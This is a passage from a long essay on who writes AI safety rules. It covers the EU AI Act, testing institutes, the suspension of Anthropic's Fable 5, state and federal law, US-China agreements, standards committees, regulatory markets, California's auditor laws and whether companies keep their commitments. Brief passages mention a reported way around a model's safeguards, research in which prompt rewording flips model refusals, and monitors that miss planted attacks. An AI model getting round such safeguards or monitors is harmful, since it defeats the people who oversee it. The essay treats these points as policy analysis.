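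The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the model's release and usually arrange an outside evaluation. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, compared with the 15 days California allows for incidents.

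OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it must still comply with the Act itself.

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, demand documents, evaluate and restrict models, order developers to reduce risks, and have models withdrawn. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

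The Commission does not approve models before their release, so a dangerous one could be on sale while officials investigate it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act has another weakness, which is that it treats an AI system as a product with fixed boundaries, stable risks and clearly identified people in charge, a description that does not fit agents.

For example, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business. Claude found suitable drinks to sell, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. A later version did better in Anthropic's office but then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's, which a test in the first office would not have predicted.

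Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that the code leaves companies too much discretion, that the AI Office and national authorities may disagree about who is responsible for an agent, and that governments struggle to pay for enough experts. They analyze the legal text. The Commission has had its new powers for only four months, which is too short to show whether it can handle agents in practice.

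### Testing without the power to block

When Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, he said companies should not "mark their own homework". The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, grew out of a task force with an initial budget of £100 million, enough to hire researchers who could otherwise work for developers. But it tests models only when their developers agree. In April 2024, Politico reported that many companies still had not let government testers see their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

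Developers have some reason to cooperate, because government testers may know more than they do about weapons and cyberattacks. A company may also show more to an institute that cannot punish it. But an institute that finds something alarming can only warn the company, its own government or the public. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up a similar body, according to the legal research institute LawAI (2026). Mackenzie Arnold, who works on American policy at LawAI, says that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that governments need the power to investigate serious incidents.

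The American institute has had less money and less stability. It opened in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and received $10 million the following March. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a new mission of supporting innovation and resisting burdensome foreign regulation. In October 2026 the administration renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A testing body that each president can redesign will struggle to build expertise or a reputation for independence.

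In May 2026, Trump postponed signing an executive order on government review of new AI models after David Sacks telephoned him on the morning of the planned signing. According to Lawfare, Sacks warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted more oversight and urged Trump to sign a slimmed-down version, which he later did. The June order describes its review of frontier models and its programme for sharing software weaknesses as voluntary, according to Just Security (2026).

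### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after showing it to officials and working with them to reduce its risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. American law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not easily tell which users were foreign. The company restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

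The public never got a full explanation. Paul Weiss mentions news reports that a company and the federal government had found a way around some of the models' safeguards. Accounts also differ on whether the order was in writing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) says Anthropic received only verbal notice, with no formal findings to contest and no chance to fix the problem first.

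Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, had already described this way of governing in *Presidential Regulation* (2025). They use the term for rules that a president imposes on the economy directly, bypassing Congress and the usual procedures of federal agencies. Presidents of both parties do this; Biden, for instance, used presidential powers to regulate AI developers. It is fast because a president does not have to publish a draft, invite comments and answer them, as an agency normally must. Courts also tend to defer to presidents on national security. Meyer and Sitaraman expect the practice to grow, partly because Congress is deadlocked and partly because the Supreme Court has made ordinary agency rules easier to strike down. They conclude that presidential regulation is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation.

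All three criticisms apply to the June order. Foreign customers had no way to know in advance that they might lose access, read the government's reasons, or predict when access would return. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly", and that this undermined its own programme to sell American AI abroad. Several European politicians responded by calling for Europe to have its own AI systems, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

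The administration also pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that executives who had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone were now asking for formal rules. But they were reluctant to complain. According to PYMNTS, one adviser to leading developers said it felt as if they were "walking on eggshells".

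The best defence of what the government did is that it acted quickly. If Fable 5 really was dangerous, a six-month process would have been useless. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reported that Trump later argued the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The June order supports his claim, and it also shows that a president who opposes binding rules may still block a model. But a statute could allow fast action and still require reasons. For example, it could let an agency suspend a model for 14 days if the agency gave the company written findings, with the suspension ending after that unless a judge extended it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) similarly calls for a clear, public process that would also bind the next administration.

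### Federal law and the states

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which means companies have to obey only the federal rule. Developers mostly prefer a ceiling because they would rather not follow 50 sets of rules.

State laws can differ without conflicting. A developer that reports an incident to both California and New York within 72 hours satisfies both laws, so the stricter deadline sets the standard. Compliance costs more when states define terms differently, ask for the same information in different formats, or impose contradictory requirements. The frontier laws of California and New York avoid most of these problems because they share their main definitions. The complaint about 50 rulebooks is stronger for AI laws in general, because states have written many unrelated rules on hiring, health care and chatbots.

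In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei objected that the country could get "the worst of both worlds", with no state action and no national policy, CNA reported in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

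An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* cites *Gonzales v. Oregon*, a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court stopped the Justice Department from using federal drug law against doctors who followed Oregon's assisted suicide law. Congress had not clearly given the department that power, and it has not passed a law displacing state AI rules either. The government could also argue that state AI laws put too heavy a burden on trade between states. That argument has some chance, since it succeeded in the 1990s against a New York law on internet pornography.

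Congress could displace state laws, but it would have to decide which ones. Many proposals spare "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that do not single out AI. A law against fraud would survive. California's SB 53 probably would not, because it targets AI companies, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. A law on all automated hiring tools would be harder to classify. LawAI says experts largely disagree about what the phrase means, so such a bill would likely lead to years of lawsuits.

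OpenAI has promoted another route, called "reverse federalism". Large states would pass closely matching laws without waiting for Congress, and these would gradually become a national standard that Congress could then adopt. New York moved in this direction when it decided to rewrite the RAISE Act to follow California's law. The approach gives legislators some experience of a rule before it covers the whole country. It also favours whatever the first state chose, in this case a disclosure law with small fines. But states that join later can add requirements, as Illinois did with audits.

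Amodei's November principles would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that obeyed it would remain liable in court for harm they caused, InfoCom reports. But the bill Anthropic gave lawmakers would have displaced state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. If Congress had passed it, Anthropic would have escaped Illinois's audits before the first one took place. Overriding state laws is much easier to defend when the federal rule is at least as strong as the rules it replaces.

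### Agreements between countries

No national law can stop a developer abroad from building a dangerous model. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not announce when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

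Such a channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked it, and a prompt explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation. But if the company had 15 days to report the break-in to California and no duty to tell the federal government, American officials might first hear about it from China and be unable to explain it promptly.

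Trump ruled out anything that would slow American companies. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he did not want to open its AI work to China because the country was at least a year ahead. The independent assessments cited earlier put the lead at three to eight months. A leader who believes the lead is long has less reason to give it up in negotiations, but also has more time to be careful.

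The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, while Chinese state media reported only that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who approves 200 AI-selected targets in ten minutes is taking part in the decision, but has only three seconds for each target. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting.

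Britain has proposed a wider compact through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the EU. The compact would cover most of the countries where companies build or buy frontier models. But the G20 has no permanent staff and cannot make binding law, so each member would have to pass its own rules and report honestly on how it applied them.

More ambitious plans are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI suggested an equivalent for superintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out how one might develop.

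In his plan, countries would first regulate their own developers. Companies would tell the government about large training runs in advance, and regulators might eventually have to approve them, as they do rocket launches. An International AI Agency would check that each country was enforcing adequate rules. A separate treaty would make advanced chips available only to countries that passed this check. To track the chips, governments would give each one an identity number, record its owners and carry out random audits. An auditor could also send a chip a coded query, and a late response would suggest that somebody was using it for secret training.

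Belfield is optimistic mainly because very few companies supply AI chips. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. A country that wanted advanced chips would therefore have a strong incentive to accept inspections.

That incentive is weaker for China, which is developing its own chips partly because of American export controls. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on more computing power, and admits that his plans would be much less compelling if it came mainly from better algorithms instead. Nuclear controls have a mixed record. The IAEA's inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the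 Non-Proliferation Treaty. A large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory because it uses as much electricity as a city, but inspectors who found one would still have to work out what its owner was training.

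## Rules written by researchers, standards bodies and licensed auditors

Few governments have the expertise to work out what a developer is training, and many experts work for developers. Some people would therefore have outsiders write more of the rules, such as academic scientists, standards committees or government-licensed private auditors. These outsiders know more about AI than most legislators and have less to gain from a weak rule than developers do. But voters did not choose them, and they can rarely enforce a rule without a government's help.

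### The 1975 Asilomar conference

The precedent people cite most often comes from biology. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

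In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar the following February to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and the participants ruled out a few entirely, such as copying genes from the most dangerous germs.

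The conference could not enforce its recommendations. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, turned them into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4). Institutions had to follow the guidelines to get NIH grants for this work.

The feared accidents did not happen, and further research suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to spread. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979. It could do this quickly because Congress had considered several bills on recombinant DNA but passed none, so there was no statute to amend. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct fits this case well. The early strictness did hinder some research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British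 military research site. The start-up Genentech beat the team with a chemically made gene, which the guidelines restricted much less.

AI resembles recombinant DNA in some ways. In both fields, people who understood the technology warned of its dangers before anyone had died, and nobody could say how large those dangers were. AI safety frameworks also match precautions to the level of danger, and Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the containment levels that biologists use.

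The comparison is much weaker on compliance. Most of the scientists in 1975 depended on public grants, so one agency could punish nearly all of them. They competed for discoveries, but few had investors or customers to lose during a pause. Genentech was founded only in 1976, and the NIH guidelines never bound private companies, which followed them voluntarily. Frontier developers are private companies with billions of dollars in revenue, and no grant agency could stop them by withholding money.

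The scientists also chose what to discuss, and the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them. In 1978 the government added more members of the public to the NIH's advisory committee. Experts could estimate how likely a bacterium was to escape, but people living nearby wanted a say in how much risk was acceptable.

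### Scientific panels that stop short of rules

Today's international panels on AI leave that decision to governments. The main one grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came from universities, think tanks and organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts.

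The United Nations has a separate panel, which the General Assembly voted to create in August 2025. The assembly appointed the panel's 40 members the following February, over American opposition. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Under the founding resolution, they are to produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula borrowed from the UN's climate panel.

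One reason for this limit is that China, the United States and the EU want different rules, and they are more likely to accept a shared account of the evidence if it does not commit them to anything. The other reason is that evidence alone cannot determine how much risk people should accept. If researchers find that a model gives dangerous help in response to one in 10,000 malicious requests, anyone deciding whether to allow the model still needs to know what else it is good for and who would bear the harm.

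*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure rate and specify the situations in which it applies. Engineers would then test whether a system stayed below it. Aviation already works like this, with a limit of one failure per billion hours for the most critical functions. Levy and Perl find no major AI framework that puts a number on acceptable risk.

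Showing that a system meets a strict limit on its failure rate takes many tests. If the system passes all of *n* independent, randomly chosen tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, the tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show a rate below one in 1,000, and about three billion to show a rate below one in a billion.

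Levy and Perl's statistical method needs fewer tests because it also uses how close the system came to each mistake. This relies on an assumption about how that closeness varies, which Levy and Perl admit does not always hold. Their method also measures accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. Someone trying to make a weapon keeps rewording requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Their approach is therefore better suited to driverless cars, their main example, than to a chatbot's safeguards against terrorists.

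Members of a panel can still recommend rules under their own names. Bengio and at least five other people who worked on the 2026 safety report co-wrote a detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers, published a month before the report. Keeping such recommendations separate lets governments use the panel's findings without accepting its members' politics. Readers may reasonably wonder whether experts who favour certain rules chose evidence that supports them, so it helps to have contributors who disagree.

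### How a committee agrees a standard

Standards organisations write rules, but they rely on governments or customers to require compliance. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and each has one vote.

A standard starts as a proposal from one of these bodies or another committee. If enough members support it, a working group of experts writes a draft, and the national bodies send comments. The group has to respond to the comments and look for a version that no important interest group firmly opposes. The draft then goes to a ballot, where it passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries voted, with 21 in favour and nine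 against, the draft would fail because 30% of the votes were against. The whole process often takes about three years.

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, make particular people responsible for them and check regularly that these measures work. A company can pay a private certifier to confirm that it does these things. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a certified company could still release a model that helps people make weapons.

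Committees often prefer rules about process because members can agree on them more easily. Their members are usually volunteers whose employers pay for their time. A large company can send several people to meetings for three years, while a charity may struggle to send one. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that criticises lobbying, found that more than half of the European AI standards committee's 143 members in early 2025 worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than a tenth came from civil society. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the AI Act's limits on agents.

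Companies have knowledge that the committees need, and their numbers on the committees do not prove that they got weak standards. The European standards were also late for other reasons. The European Commission asked for them about a year before legislators finished the law, so the committees were drafting while its text was still changing. They had to cover ten subjects, including data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. They had hoped to reuse more international standards, but ISO's mostly address risks to the organisation that uses them, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In October 2025 the European bodies decided to let some drafts skip the final vote, which saves months but gives objectors one less chance to stop a bad standard.

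Delay matters because only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. Until one exists for data quality, for example, a company selling recruitment software must produce its own proof that its data is good enough.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that these standards form part of EU law, although private committees write them. In 2024 it ruled that the public must have free access to a set of toy safety standards, which people previously had to buy. The committees can therefore make political decisions. A standard on bias in recruitment software has to say how large a difference between men's and women's error rates is acceptable, or let each company choose its own figure. Elected legislators could make that choice themselves and let the committee decide how to measure the difference.

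### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted something faster than a committee and more expert than a government agency. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), they proposed that governments create a market in regulation. It would work like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
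2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence. They have to convince the government that their methods would achieve the result.
3. Every AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.
4. The chosen regulator writes detailed rules for the company, monitors it and penalises it for violations.
5. The government audits the regulators and takes away the licence of any that fail to achieve the result.

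One private regulator might send inspectors to read a developer's test records, while another might write software that monitors the tests continuously. If the software worked equally well and cost half as much, developers would switch to it without any change in the law. Private regulators could also pay higher salaries than governments can. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board already oversees several bodies that regulate lawyers, and some law firms can choose between them.

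This model differs from a FINRA-style body because several private regulators compete. It also differs from ordinary auditing because those regulators write many of the rules instead of only checking compliance.

The fifth step is the hardest for frontier models. A government can count car accidents, but it may not see a catastrophe until it is too late. Suppose six developers each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year under a lax regulator, and a one in 10,000 chance under a good one. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 94% with the lax regulator and 99% with the good one. The government could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which kind of regulator it had licensed. It would have to measure something more frequent, such as how many planted attacks a developer's monitors miss, and hope that this reflects the risk of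 catastrophe.

### California's SB 813

California has adopted part of this idea. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the state Senate approved the final version 37 to 0. The law lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes the tests and methods it would use. The agency can suspend or remove a verifier for reasons such as poor work, conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity.

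SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier, as its text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states directly. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards based on existing law and more advanced standards based on the best current practice. Under the signed law, the agency publishes criteria for choosing verifiers, but no safety result that the verifiers have to achieve, so the law leaves out the first and third steps of Hadfield and Clark's plan.

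A developer may still want an audit for legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of its maker under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning is unclear but that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit could also count against a company that ignored the auditor's warnings, which gives developers with problems to hide a reason not to volunteer.

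A companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. From 2029 these auditors must register with the state. They may not check their own earlier work, accept an audit if a financial interest would impair their judgement, or assign an audit to someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

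OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The alliance objected that California was adding its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies have already done for similar purposes. Waiting for finished standards would also have drawbacks, as the European delays show.

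Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved their deadlines forward by about a year. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) tells the agency to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and set up the register of auditors by December 2027. It also asks for advice on stricter rules, including placing verifiers inside developers' laboratories.

The resulting report came out on 18 November. Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers, and it comes much closer to her original plan. The state would set baseline standards and require developers to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These are only recommendations,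 and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

| | Regulatory markets (2019) | SB 813 as signed | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety goal? | The government | Nobody; the state sets criteria for verifiers | The state, through baseline standards |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer | The developer | Possibly state officials |
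| What can happen to a bad verifier? | It loses its licence | It loses its designation | It loses its licence |

The details come from CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and the governor's announcement. CalMatters notes that the recommendations cover only catastrophic risks, not discrimination, job losses or children's mental health. The advisers argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms.

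### What a frontier audit would examine

California still has to decide what a good audit involves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed answer so far. Under its proposal, auditors would examine the whole company and not just its models. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and best practice elsewhere. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

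Auditors would examine models that only a company's own staff use, as well as products on sale, and how managers make decisions about safety. They would have access to confidential records and details of model training, and could interview employees.

They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
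- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, so that they depend less on the company's word and can assess risks across the company. The leading developers should reach it soon.
- **Level 3** requires auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

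Suppose a developer claims that agents in its cybersecurity tests cannot reach the internet. A Level 1 auditor might read the company's description of its network and try to get one agent to reach the internet. A Level 2 auditor might also inspect the network logs and question the engineers. To reach Level 4, the auditor would need to be sure that the company had not altered the logs or hidden a second set of computers. Today's auditors cannot rule that out, so even a good report may depend on the company's honesty.

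Models also change after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that it lapse automatically when the facts behind it change. The annual audits in Illinois's law would leave long gaps unless a new release or a serious incident also triggered a review.

There may be too few people to do all this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues recommend that evaluators draw on experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) also reports his warning that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment is compulsory. That supports writing demanding requirements, but it is a poor reason to keep audits voluntary, since a company with serious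 problems could then avoid one.

### When developers pay their auditors

The most serious objection to private verifiers is that developers will hire the most lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies are the usual example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned home loans into securities paid agencies to rate those securities. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion, choose the most favourable and pay the others little or nothing. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. Bad models and falling house prices also contributed, but an agency that was stricter than its competitors could expect to lose business.

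AI evaluators already face similar pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This would stop the rating agencies' worst practice, but the verifier would still hope for future work from the developer. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer, and a critical report would create a 40% chance of losing the next five years of business. The report would cost the verifier $20 million on average, even though this year's fee was safe.

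A government could remove that drawback by choosing verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

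Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it does not isolate the effect of random assignment. It is also much easier to check an auditor's work by measuring a factory's smoke again than by retesting an AI model's ability to deceive.

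Getting such a system adopted can be hard. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put it into practice.

California's November report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool funding for evaluations, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to let evaluators decide what to publish. If one group missed a danger or kept quiet about it, another might report it. Brundage and colleagues propose a national body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting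 Oversight Board.

Pooled money would not help METR much, because METR says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. The pressure on it comes from needing access to their models, which a company can refuse. A legal right of access, or an official who assigns auditors that a company must admit, would address this better than a new way of paying them. With so few auditors, assignment by lot might send a group that specialises in biology to a company whose main danger is hacking. Officials could instead form teams with mixed skills and assign the teams at random.

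Somebody also has to check the auditors' work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If an auditor ran 50 tests and falsified five, an official who repeated ten of them at random would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one false result. If the auditor falsified only one, the chance would be 20%. A government that licensed private auditors would therefore need its own testing institute, with staff skilled enough to repeat the most difficult tests.

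## Tests of each author: kept promises, lobbying and expertise

Most arguments about who should write AI safety rules rest on predictions. Critics of self-regulation expect companies to drop their promises when keeping them costs money. Critics of government regulation expect officials to give in to the companies or to misunderstand what they are regulating. Developers made their first formal promises to governments in 2023, so some evidence now exists on all of these predictions, though it has large gaps.

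### Do companies keep the rules they write?

The 2023 White House commitments are a good test because they are the oldest. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole group settled the disagreements.

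The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple did worst, with 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also prints 22.9% for this average, which cannot be right. Only five companies scored above zero, and none scored above two-thirds, so the average could not exceed 21%.)

A company scored zero on a question if it had published nothing relevant. But most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The scoring was generous elsewhere. On labelling AI-generated images and sound, 14 companies got full marks, many because they did not make such models. All 16 got credit for reporting what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. The researchers also could not tell whether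 companies would have done the same things without promising to. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how many promises the companies broke than of how hard it is for an outsider to find out.

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, did better than the other ten, averaging 74% compared with 41%. That is mildly encouraging for the White House accord of September 2026, since four of its six signatories belonged to the forum when the researchers scored them.

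Promises with dates are easier to check. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would update it within three months, but did not do so until August. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google called the first version experimental, so the argument was partly about what counts as a release, which a company that writes its own rules can usually define for itself.

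The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades developers on whether their practices are good enough, regardless of what they promised. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The areas include risk assessment and existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

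| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F |

Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). No company scored above C− on existential safety.

These grades depend heavily on who was grading. The institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Each reviewer could also decide how much weight to give each indicator. A reader who thinks extinction is far-fetched therefore has little reason to care about the overall grades. All three companies with an F had ignored the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about them. Mistral told Axios that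 the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safeguards.

The reviewers' specific complaints are more useful because they concern who inside a company can enforce its rules. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that connects a failed test to the decision to release a model.

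### Rewriting a promise before it applies

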